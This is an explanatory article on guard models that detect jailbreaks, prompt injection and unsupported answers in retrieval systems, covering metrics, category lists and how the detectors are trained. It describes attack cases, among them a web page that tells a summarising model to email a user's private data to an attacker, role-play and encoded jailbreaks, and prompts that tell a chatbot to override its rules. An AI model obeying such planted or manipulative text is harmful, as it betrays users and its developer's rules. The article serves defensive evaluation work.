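# Detecting jailbreaks and retrieval-augmented generation hallucinations with separate guard models

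## What guard models, jailbreaks and unsupported answers are

A guard model labels prompts or responses as acceptable or not, and is separate from the language model that answers the user. Companies that run chatbots and search assistants use guard models to check prompts before they reach the answering model, to check its responses, or both. Many of the best-known guard models are harmful-content filters, trained to recognise predefined categories of harmful text, such as hate, violence or sexual content.

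Two common failures don't fit well into such lists. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to get a model to do something its safety training or rules forbid. An unsupported answer is one in which a language model, working from documents that a search step fetched, makes at least one claim that those documents contradict or do not support. People write jailbreaks deliberately, but unsupported answers are unintended and usually read as polite, harmless prose.

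### One request through a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with documents fetched to help answer it. Developers use RAG because a model is trained only on public data that existed at the time. Anything private or more recent has to go into the prompt, as Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* explains.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrate one such exchange with an imaginary financial assistant. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else in the model's input, the developer tells the model to be a helpful, concise financial assistant. A user asks for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020. The system searches its stored documents, finds an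 announcement of ACME's results and a set of accounts for the period ending March 31, and copies both into the model's input. These retrieved documents are called the context. The model then answers that net income was $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier.

A guard model can read this exchange at three points. It can read the user's prompt before the answering model does, which is the natural place to look for a jailbreak. After the search, it can read the context to check that the documents are relevant to the question and contain no hidden instructions. It can also read the answer before the user sees it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that each reading requires another model run.

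Some checks fit only one of these points. According to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, checking whether documents support an answer requires the source, the question and the answer, so this check can run only on output. A guard may also need earlier turns of the conversation. In the ACME exchange, the user goes on to ask about "their" operating cash flow, and a guard that read only this second question could not tell who "their" refers to. IBM, which publishes a family of guard models, treats judging the last turn of a conversation as a different use from judging a single prompt or response.

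### Jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injection

In a plainly harmful request, the user asks outright for something forbidden. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind IBM's guard models, gives the example of a user who asks how to figure out the PIN code to a phone. In a jailbreak, the user also tries to get around the restrictions. Microsoft's documentation for its Prompt Shields detector lists four kinds of jailbreak: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversation turns inside a single message, role-play, and encoded text.

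Role-play and encoding are not harmful in themselves, and people ask chatbots to play characters every day. The user's goal need not be dangerous either. In one prompt that IBM uses to demonstrate jailbreak detection, the user asks the model to imagine being a bad doctor who always makes mean comments, and to diagnose a headache. Human judges also find it hard to decide which prompts are jailbreaks. When Padhi and colleagues had three people label each prompt by category, the agreement score was 0.725 for jailbreaking and at least 0.817 for every other category.

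*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), counts an attack on a guarded model as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the answering model still produces harmful content. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer reaching the user. The pass rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that the guard lets through, whether or not the answering model then complies. If a guard lets through 30 of 100 jailbreak prompts and the answering model refuses 18 of those 30, the pass rate is 30% and the attack success rate is 12%. A mediocre guard can therefore have a low attack success rate if the answering model refuses most jailbreak prompts itself.

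Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Someone else plants instructions in text that the model will read. Simon Willison, who coined the term, gives an example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A user asks a model to summarise a web page containing a line that tells the model to retrieve the user's private data and email it to an attacker, and there is a good chance that the model will do it. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. In a RAG system the planted text arrives with the retrieved documents, so a guard that checks only the user's prompt will miss it.

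People use the term "prompt injection" loosely. Willison complains that many now take it to mean jailbreaking. Microsoft separates "user prompt attacks" from "document attacks" but describes the first as a form of prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues apply the term to both, and call it "indirect" when the attack is planted in a document. Anyone comparing detectors has to check which attack a product's "prompt injection" score covers.

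### Groundedness and relevance

Groundedness means that the context supports every claim in an answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a statement *s* as supported by a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's running example, a chatbot is asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies that he was 25. The source gives Harrison's date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age at the time. The listener has to work out who "he" is and which moment the question concerns, then subtract one date from the other. The paper counts the reply as supported. A detector that only searched for matching words could find a "25" in the source, but only as the day of the month on which Harrison was born.

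Rashkin and colleagues do not judge factuality in this test, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate check. An answer can therefore be true but unsupported. Suppose the context contains only two sentences, that London is the capital of the UK and that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. A user asks for the capital of Japan, and the model answers that it is Tokyo, which hosted the Summer Olympics in 1964. Both claims are true, but the context contains nothing about the Olympics, so the answer is unsupported.

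An answer can also be grounded but false, if the retrieved document is wrong. Suppose the system retrieves a history handout that misprints the date of the Battle of Hastings as 1065. The answer "1065" would count as grounded and the correct date, 1066, as ungrounded. A tool that edited answers to match their sources would change 1066 to 1065. Microsoft, whose groundedness detector has an optional correction feature of this type, advises developers to cross-check historical sources against trusted academic databases.

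Products differ in how strictly they define "support." AWS offers two settings. The stricter one lowers the score if the answer contains any information that isn't in the source, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, while the other allows for reasoning. *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering in companies, has its grader mark common knowledge as supported. The Olympics sentence could fail one of these checks and pass another. *WinSyn* also scores an answer by the share of its claims that are supported, with half credit for partial support. An answer with nine supported claims and one invented claim scores 0.9, although the answer as a whole is still unsupported.

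Two related properties concern the question. Context relevance is whether the retrieved documents help answer the question. Padhi and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the history of treaty making?" paired with a passage on the legal implications of signing a treaty, which is on topic but doesn't help. Answer relevance is whether the answer addresses the question. In AWS's example, a user asks for the capital of Japan and the model replies "The capital of UK is London", which is true and grounded but doesn't answer the question. In a subtler example from Padhi and colleagues, a user asks in which month the Australian football season originally began and is told when it begins now.

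Developers often run the three checks together. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* says that the team behind TruLens, an open-source evaluation tool, introduced them as the "RAG triad" in 2023. TruLens' *RAG Triad* says that good results on all three give confidence that an application is "free from hallucination". That holds only if hallucination means an unsupported answer, the narrow sense of "RAG hallucination". The answer "1065" passes all three checks because the misprinted handout is relevant and the answer follows it and addresses the question, but the user still gets the wrong year. A failure of context relevance also does not mean that the answer is unsupported, since a model that receives useless documents can say that it does not know.

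### Why developers want a separate model

In safety training, developers adjust the answering model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, until the model declines most harmful requests. Models trained this way remain open to jailbreaks, which is the reason *GLiGuard* (2026) gives for adding moderation outside the model. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) also note in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* that safety training means modifying the model itself and is costly to update after release.

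A guard model needs only text as input. Sai and colleagues write the task as a function, (ŷᵖ, ŷʳ) = G(x, s), where x is the user's prompt, s is the model's response, and ŷᵖ and ŷʳ are their safety labels. A groundedness check adds the context as a third input. Neither version depends on which model wrote the response, so the same guard can check several answering models, including ones that a developer rents from another company and cannot retrain. *SaplingGuard* (2026) calls this approach "model-agnostic". When a new kind of jailbreak appears, the developer can retrain the guard without changing the answering model.

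*Safety Beyond the Interface* argues that external guards miss everything that happens inside the answering model, and that by the time a filter checks the response, an injected instruction has already affected the model. External guards also add to the user's wait, because many are themselves language models with billions of parameters.

### How to score a detector

Many guards produce a score and flag items that score above a threshold the developer picks. Some products reverse the scale. AWS gives well-grounded answers high scores and blocks answers that score below the threshold, so raising the threshold blocks more answers instead of fewer.

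The standard measures all start from counts of right and wrong decisions. Here are invented ones for a guard that has read 1,000 prompts, 100 of them jailbreaks:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real failures that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. For a jailbreak detector, the pass rate is the share of jailbreaks it misses, here 0.20. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real failures, here 80 of 125, or 0.64. Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, more than a third of this guard's alarms are false, because harmless prompts outnumber jailbreaks nine to one. Precision drops further as failures get rarer.

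F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a guard cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 does not count the 855 harmless prompts that the guard correctly passed. Balanced accuracy includes them by averaging the share of failures caught and the share of harmless items passed, which gives (0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.875. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because a guard that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

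All of these figures change when the developer moves the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that the detector scores a random failure above a random harmless item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Suppose two jailbreaks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The jailbreak scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a jailbreak and a harmless prompt, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUC measures only how well a detector ranks items, two detectors with the same AUC can produce quite different numbers of false alarms at the threshold a developer actually uses.

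An average over several test sets depends on how the sets are weighted. Sai and colleagues report two average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for how well Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, recognises harmful prompts across five test sets. The average is 79.9 if each set counts equally and 67.5 if each counts in proportion to its size. The second is lower because the guard had its worst score, 53.1, on the largest set.

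## Why harmful-content filters miss both failures

A harmful-content filter matches text against a fixed list of harms. It can miss jailbreaks, mainly because the list has no entry for them. It can miss unsupported answers for the same reason, and also because the evidence of the failure lies outside the text that the filter reads.

### What a filter reads and what it learns

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a typical filter. The paper *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories and definitions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the required output format. The output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot tells the user to steal one from the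 zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under "Criminal Planning".

Meta also trained Llama Guard to disregard anything outside its list of categories, so that developers could switch categories off. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label from unsafe to safe. As a result, the model learned to label even harmful text as safe when no listed category applies.

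Judging whether an answer is grounded requires comparing it with the retrieved document. The answer "The film was first shown on July 16, 1964" is grounded if the document gives that date, but not if the document gives July 17. A filter that reads only the question and the answer gets identical input in both cases, so it must give both the same label and get one wrong. On a test set built from such pairs, its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing, however large the model or its training set. On real answers it might do a little better, since some invented claims are implausible on their own.

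A harmful-content filter usually has the text it needs to detect a jailbreak, but its labels describe a different property. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, write a prompt as X = S(G, F), where G is the goal (the task the user wants done), F is the framing (how the user presents it), and S combines the two into text. Filter categories such as violence or fraud describe goals, while "jailbreak" describes what the user hopes the framing will do to the model. A prompt can therefore be harmful without being a jailbreak, like the plain request for a phone's PIN code, or be a jailbreak without being harmful, like the mild "bad doctor" role-play.

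An attacker can also spread the attempt over several turns, each harmless when read alone. Llama Guard's first training set contained no such cases, because Inan and colleagues kept only the opening message of each conversation and generated a single reply to it. Llama Guard 4, the current version, accepts longer conversations, but with the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* it still judges only the last message, using the earlier turns as background.

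### The category lists

Google publishes a similar family of filters called ShieldGemma. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes the text models, and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a later model for images. None of the four lists below has an entry for jailbreaks or groundedness.

| Filter | Reads | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Prompts and responses | Violence and hate; sexual content; guns and illegal weapons; regulated or controlled substances; suicide and self-harm; criminal planning |
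| Llama Guard 4 | Prompts and responses, including images that accompany text | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex crimes; child exploitation; defamation; specialized advice; privacy; intellectual property; indiscriminate weapons; hate; self-harm; sexual content; elections; code interpreter abuse |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Prompts and responses | Sexually explicit information; hate speech; dangerous content; harassment; violence; obscenity and profanity |
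| ShieldGemma 2 (2025) | Images | Sexually explicit content; violence and gore; dangerous content |

Some entries in the filters' category lists come close to covering jailbreaks. "Code interpreter abuse" in Llama Guard 4 covers attacks on the software that runs a model's code, such as breaking out of its isolated environment. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, this entry is meant for chatbots that call tools and is an addition to a standard list from the industry group MLCommons. It concerns attacks on the computer system, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's own rules.

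Two other categories in Llama Guard 4 concern falsehood. "Defamation" covers verifiably false statements that are likely to injure a living person's reputation, and "elections" covers incorrect information about how, when or where to vote. Both depend on whether a statement is true, not on whether the context supports it. If a retrieved leaflet misprinted an election date, an answer that copied the date would be grounded but would break the elections rule, and an answer that gave the correct date would pass even though the leaflet didn't support it.

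ShieldGemma's policy mentions something like jailbreaks. It prohibits inputs that may not be harmful themselves but that users have "intentionally crafted to manipulate" the model into harmful responses. The model applies this policy one harm type at a time, with rules such as that a prompt must not contain or seek hateful content, so a jailbreak counts only if the user is seeking something in the six categories. If a customer talks a shop's chatbot into ignoring its instructions about refunds, none of the six applies. The 2025 release doesn't change this for text. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page lists the new image model alongside the 2024 models, which still handle text.

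Meta handles jailbreaks with a different model, which labels prompts as benign or malicious, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. Meta defines jailbreaks as instructions designed to override a model's safety and security features. This definition refers to the prompt's purpose and doesn't mention harmful content.

### Two examples from IBM

IBM's Granite Guardian has separate criteria for jailbreaking and for groundedness. IBM's documentation demonstrates both on text that looks harmless.

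The groundedness example concerns *Eat*, a 45-minute film by Andy Warhol. According to the context, the filmmaker Jonas Mekas first showed it on July 16, 1964, at the Washington Square Gallery at 530 West Broadway. The context also includes Mekas's dates of birth and death, December 24, 1922 and January 23, 2019. In the answer under test, Mekas first shows the film at the same gallery on December 24, 1922, his date of birth.

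Every phrase in this answer occurs in the context, including the wrong date, which is Mekas's birthday. A tool that only counted shared words would therefore give the answer a high score. A harmful-content filter would also pass it, because a mistaken screening date harms nobody. Someone who knew when Mekas was born would see that the claim is absurd, but the answer doesn't mention his birth. Granite Guardian flags the answer. In its written reasoning, it picks out the sentence about the first showing and the sentence about Mekas, compares the dates, identifies the 1922 date as a birthday, and marks "on December 24, 1922" as the error.

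IBM's jailbreak example is the "bad doctor" prompt about a headache, which Granite Guardian also flags. IBM's definition of jailbreaking covers deliberately manipulating a model into producing harmful, undesired or inappropriate content, and the mean comments the user requests presumably count as undesired.

A content filter might flag the same prompt for a different reason. Llama Guard 4 has a category for specialized medical advice, which could apply to a request for a diagnosis, but it would apply equally to a polite question about a headache with no role-play. ShieldGemma's harassment category might cover the mean comments, although it concerns abuse aimed at another person, and here the user is asking for it. The developer would not learn from either flag that someone was trying to change how the model behaves.

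### Disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak

A reasonable person could deny that the "bad doctor" prompt is a jailbreak, and IBM's other examples don't settle what counts as one. Padhi and colleagues' paper gives a sample jailbreak in which a user asks, out of curiosity, what rules people commonly follow when choosing passwords. It contains no role-play or pressure. The example in the guidelines for training-data annotators is a user who calls the model humanity's only hope and asks for help hacking into a computer. That request is openly harmful, and an annotator could just as easily have labelled it "unethical behavior".

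The annotators agreed less on jailbreaking than on any other risk, and less for responses (0.670) than for prompts (0.725). The lower score for responses makes sense, because it is often hard to tell from a response what the user was trying to do. IBM's finished model checks only prompts for jailbreaking.

People can agree much better when the jailbreaks are blatant. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. As a check, three people sorted 200 of them and 200 ordinary prompts into the two groups. Their agreement was 0.925 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Padhi and colleagues don't name their statistic and the tasks differed. Most of the jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now* came from places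 where users had already tagged them as such, and the prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words). IBM's first batch was opening messages from a general dataset about harmlessness, and its annotators chose from eight categories.

If a developer settles disagreements between annotators by majority vote, as Google did for ShieldGemma, a prompt that split them two to one gets the same label as one they all agreed on. A detector trained on these labels learns one group's judgment of what is harmful. Some of its apparent mistakes on a test set labeled by another group will be differences of opinion between the two groups.

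Merging labels adds a further problem. ToxicChat, a widely used test set, labels toxic prompts and jailbreaks separately. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of cases in which a detector's verdict differed from the dataset's label. Combining the two labels into a single safe-or-unsafe verdict can produce systematic disagreement, especially when the chatbot refused a jailbreak. The prompt was then an attack but the exchange ended harmlessly, so whether "unsafe" is correct depends on whether the label describes the prompt or the exchange.

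### Moderation tools and jailbreaks in 2023

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built that test set by sampling 10,166 real messages sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in March and April 2023. While labelling toxic messages, they noticed users trying to trick the chatbot into toxic output with text that seemed partly harmless, and they labelled these jailbreaks separately. They then ran four existing moderation tools on half of the data. They also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, first on six older toxicity datasets combined and then on the other half of ToxicChat.

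| Detector | Precision | Recall, all toxic prompts | Recall, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

HateBERT caught the most jailbreaks of the four existing tools, but about 15 of every 16 prompts it flagged were harmless. OpenAI's tool caught only a tenth of the jailbreaks, but it did hardly better on toxic prompts in general, so its result is weak evidence about jailbreaks in particular. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the fact that earlier tools and datasets mostly dealt with social media posts, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions.

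The two RoBERTa rows are better evidence about labels. When trained on the older datasets, the model caught 37.2% of toxic prompts but only 5.1% of jailbreaks. After training on ToxicChat, it caught a larger share of jailbreaks than of toxic prompts overall. A small classifier could therefore learn to recognise jailbreaks once its training data included them. A version that read only the chatbot's replies caught 54.4% of jailbreaks, so prompts were more useful for detecting them. However, jailbreaks made up only 1.75% of the data, which leaves roughly 90 in the test half. Both halves also came from the same website in the same two weeks, so many of the test jailbreaks may have resembled those in the training half.

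Shen and colleagues combined jailbreak prompts from their collection with questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and sent them to GPT-3.5. The average attack success rate was 0.685. They then added three outside safeguards, one at a time. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checked the response for 11 kinds of content, such as violence and hate, lowered the rate by 0.091. A moderation model from the OpenChatKit project, which checked both the question and the response, lowered it by 0.030. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which asked a second language model whether the question broke the rules, lowered it by 0.019.

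The category lists partly explain this weak result. The restricted topics included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which are not harmful content in the usual sense. OpenAI's tool helped most on physical harm, where it cut the average success rate by 0.192, compared with 0.049 on fraud and malware.

The same tool did far better against the most effective jailbreak for each topic. It lowered their average success rate by 0.431, and by 0.833 on health questions, a topic that doesn't fit any of the listed kinds of harm. Shen and colleagues left the causes for later work, but one possible cause in their data is that some successful jailbreaks also instruct the model to swear in every sentence. In one case, the model answered a question about joint pain with dangerous advice and a stream of obscenities. A filter that checks responses can catch the obscenities without recognising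 the jailbreak or assessing the medical advice.

### Newer filters

Developers have since trained filters on prompts that are harder to recognise. For ShieldGemma, Google used a language model to generate prompts meant to draw out harmful content, along with more difficult variants. Three people then labelled each of about 15,000 selected examples. Many of these prompts may not be jailbreaks in the usual sense. For example, Google's pipeline generated a candidate for hate speech in which a restaurant worker asks for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Such examples still train a filter to rely on more than offensive words.

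The ShieldGemma team reports F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.73 on ToxicChat for its three model sizes, compared with 0.254 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.616 for the first Llama Guard. These scores cover toxic prompts as a whole, so they don't measure how many jailbreaks the models caught. The scores are also "optimal", meaning the team used the threshold that gave the best result on the test data.

Padhi and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.177 for the largest ShieldGemma model on ToxicChat, against 0.729 in Google's test. They counted jailbreaks as harmful even where the toxicity label was negative, which made the task harder. They also asked the model about only one of its six harm types, "dangerous content", and used a fixed threshold of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.880, which means it usually scored harmful prompts above harmless ones, so much of the low F1 probably came from the threshold.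 A developer who used those settings would still miss most of the harmful prompts.

In the same test, the first Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.955, slightly above the 0.940 of the larger Granite Guardian model, even though Llama Guard has no jailbreak category and IBM had included jailbreaks in Granite Guardian's training data. Many of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat are openly toxic, which favours a content filter.

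Farzam and colleagues tested prompts from an automated attack that rewrites a harmful request, without changing its goal, until a model complies. Llama Guard's accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.75 in tests with three answering models. The F1 scores reported with these figures are consistent with a test set made up entirely of jailbreaks, in which case accuracy equals recall. The filter would then have caught most of these attacks, because the prompts still contained the harmful request, but missed at least a quarter of them. The figures don't measure how many harmless prompts it would flag.

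Real attackers often use less disguise than this. Cisco Talos, a security research group, recovered hackers' chat logs and reported in August 2026 that most of the time the hackers just claimed to have permission to do what they were asking for.

The case against content filters is therefore weaker for jailbreaks than for unsupported answers. If the harmful request stays visible, or the response is harmful, an ordinary filter has a fair chance of catching the attack, and a developer can add jailbreaks to its training data without changing the filter's inputs. More examples of harmful text would not help a filter judge groundedness, because it needs the retrieved documents and training labels based on whether those documents support the answer.

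Llama Guard accepts new categories written into its instructions, so a developer could try defining one for unsupported claims and pasting the retrieved documents into the user's message. But the filter would then be used as a groundedness detector without having been trained as one. None of the 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's staff labelled for the first Llama Guard had a label for whether a document supported an answer. Meta also trained that model on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, and a few long documents could exceed that length even without the answer.

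## How jailbreak detectors are built and trained

Developers of a jailbreak detector have to choose what text it checks, how to score that text and what examples to train it on. Wang and colleagues divide existing designs into rule-based guards, trained classifiers and guards that rely on a large language model. A rule can be as simple as a search pattern for phone numbers. Some simple classifiers flag any prompt whose perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text seems to a language model) is above a threshold. Wang and colleagues consider trained classifiers better than rules at handling new jailbreaks. The harmless examples in a classifier's training data matter as much as the attacks.

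### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 1,000 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts, mostly recipes and homework questions. 600 of the jailbreaks ask the model to play a character, but only 10 of the harmless prompts do. The detector can label nearly all of these role-play prompts correctly by treating phrases like "pretend you are" as signs of an attack, without learning anything about what the user wants the character to do.

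A detector that has learned to treat role-play as a sign of a jailbreak will flag a student who asks a chatbot to play a waiter in Paris for French practice, and it may miss jailbreaks that contain no role-play. The developer might not notice, because a rule that flagged all role-play could have a false-positive rate of only 1% on a test set collected in the same way as the training data. The rate would rise to 30% in a language-learning app where 30% of harmless prompts involve role-play.

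Now suppose the developer adds 600 harmless role-play prompts to the training set. About half of the role-play prompts (600 of 1,210) are now jailbreaks, so role-play wording alone no longer predicts the label. The detector has to learn another difference between the two groups, such as an instruction to drop the model's rules. Researchers call these harmless look-alikes contrastive examples or hard negatives. They need to resemble the jailbreaks in other ways too. If the harmless role-play prompts were all short and the jailbreaks were all long, the detector could learn to classify prompts by length instead.

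### Small encoder classifiers

Meta's Prompt Guard is an encoder, a type of model that reads a text and outputs scores for a fixed set of labels instead of writing a reply. According to *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the 2024 version, Meta made it by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a multilingual model from Microsoft. It has 86 million parameters, plus 192 million for representing words, and is small enough to run without a graphics processor. The training data combined ordinary web text, user prompts and instructions with public collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Meta added synthetic injections and data from its own attacks on earlier versions of the model.

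The 2024 model has three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. It gives each label *k* a raw score zₖ, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A developer checks a user's prompt with the jailbreak probability alone, but checks a retrieved document with the sum of the injection and jailbreak probabilities, because users are expected to give a model instructions and web pages are not. In Meta's example, the sum is 0.02 for a harmless status message from another program and 0.97 for a message with a planted instruction.

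Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens at a time. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected were longer than that on average. Meta advises developers to split longer inputs and scan the pieces in parallel, but this won't help if every piece looks harmless by itself.

Meta replaced the model with Prompt Guard 2 in 2025 and still offered that version in August 2026. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the new model has only two labels, benign and malicious, because the injection label proved "too broad to be useful". A prompt counts as malicious if it explicitly tries to override the developer's or user's instructions, even if its content is harmless and the attempt is unlikely to succeed. This definition should cover a customer telling a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund rules, but not ordinary role-play.

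Meta also changed the training objective. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta added a penalty based on "energy", which in its standard form is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is strongly negative when one of the raw scores is very high. The penalty applies when a harmless prompt produces strongly negative energy, which makes the model less likely to become overconfident about the harmless examples in its training set.

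Meta had tested the first version partly on prompts from the same distribution as its training data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For the second version, it built a private benchmark from separate datasets and ran both versions on the English part:

| Model | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
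| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

The first version has an excellent AUC, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it misses almost four in five jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts evidently scored very high, so a developer who wanted few false alarms had to set the threshold above the scores of most attacks. Meta credits the improvement to the new loss function, but Meta also enlarged the training data, and the model card doesn't separate the two effects.

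An outside test gives some support to the low false-positive rate. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports that Prompt Guard 2 flags 3.2% of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The model card *prompt guard oss small* reports higher false-positive rates for another small detector, 20.9% on one outside test set and 83.4% on another.

Meta warns that attackers can design prompts specifically to fool Prompt Guard, whose weights are public. It also recommends that developers fine-tune the model on prompts from their own application, since the same instruction can be an attack in one product and normal use in another.

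### Language models that output a label

A larger guard can use a language model's general knowledge to work out the real request in a disguised prompt. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained it to read a prompt and a response and generate three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

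The refusal label helps developers find models that refuse too much. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label can't distinguish them.

WildGuard checks for harmful requests, including disguised ones, but has no separate label for jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 checks for attempts to override instructions, so it would suit the refund attack, while WildGuard would suit a harmful request framed as fiction with no explicit override.

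To build the training set, Rao and colleagues first generated plain harmful and harmless prompts covering 13 types of risk. The harmless ones included questions that only sound dangerous and questions about sensitive but acceptable topics. The researchers then rewrote prompts of both kinds in the style of jailbreaks using WildTeaming, a tool that draws on tactics from real chatbot conversations. This produced 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless attack-style prompts. The disguise alone is little help in telling the two groups apart, because they are almost equal in size and were disguised with the same tool.

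The dataset is large, but some of its labels are uncertain. GPT-4 assigned many of them and agreed with human annotators on 92% of prompts in a sample of 500 items. The labels for 1,888 prompts from real users came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which missed most toxic prompts in Lin and colleagues' test. Some of the real-user prompts marked harmless may therefore be harmful, but real-user prompts make up only about 2% of the training data.

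When Rao and colleagues removed the attack-style prompts from the training data, F1 on attack-style test prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1 out of 100. This is evidence that training on attack-style prompts helps. However, they removed the harmful and harmless ones together, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the harmless ones contribute.

They also used WildGuard to check the prompts and responses of Tulu 2, an open chatbot model. The attack success rate fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the system refused only one of 250 harmless attack-style prompts (0.4%). The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, a dataset made with WildTeaming. The same tool generated attacks in WildGuard's training data, so WildGuard might do worse against attacks made by other methods.

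### Guards that reason before they judge

GuardReasoner performs the same three labelling tasks as WildGuard but writes out its reasoning first. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) took about 127,000 labelled examples from four existing datasets, including WildGuard's. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and asked for the steps that lead to those labels, which produced about 460,000 reasoning steps.

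They then trained three Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, in two stages. In the first stage, each model learned to write GPT-4o's reasoning R and the correct labels Y when given the instructions I, the prompt X and the response S. The loss is the average of

−log P(R, Y | I, X, S)

The second stage concentrated on borderline cases. Liu and colleagues had the model answer each training example several times and kept the examples it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For each example, they paired a right answer with a wrong one and trained the model to prefer the right one, using direct preference optimisation. They weighted each pair between 0.8 and 1.2, giving more weight to examples the model had got wrong more often.

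Most of the improvement came from the first stage. The largest model's F1 on harmful prompts was 66.1 after training on the labels alone, 80.4 after the first stage and 81.1 after the second. The 66.1 is unusually low, though. The same base model scored 74.3 when Liu and colleagues trained it on labels from WildGuard's dataset alone, so a fairer estimate of the benefit of reasoning is about seven points. WildGuard itself, which doesn't reason, scored 78.0 on these test sets.

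Liu and colleagues also suggest that GuardReasoner is better than its scores indicate, because some of its apparent errors come from wrong labels in the test sets. After three annotators relabelled such cases, F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. However, the annotators could see the model's verdicts and explanations, and they reviewed only cases that had been counted as errors. Both choices favour the model, so the corrected score is probably too high.

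Reasoning makes a guard model slower to run and train. The largest GuardReasoner generates about 260 tokens per check and takes 35.8 milliseconds, compared with 17 tokens and 13.9 milliseconds for the version that outputs only labels. Training takes 30.5 GPU hours instead of 21.3.

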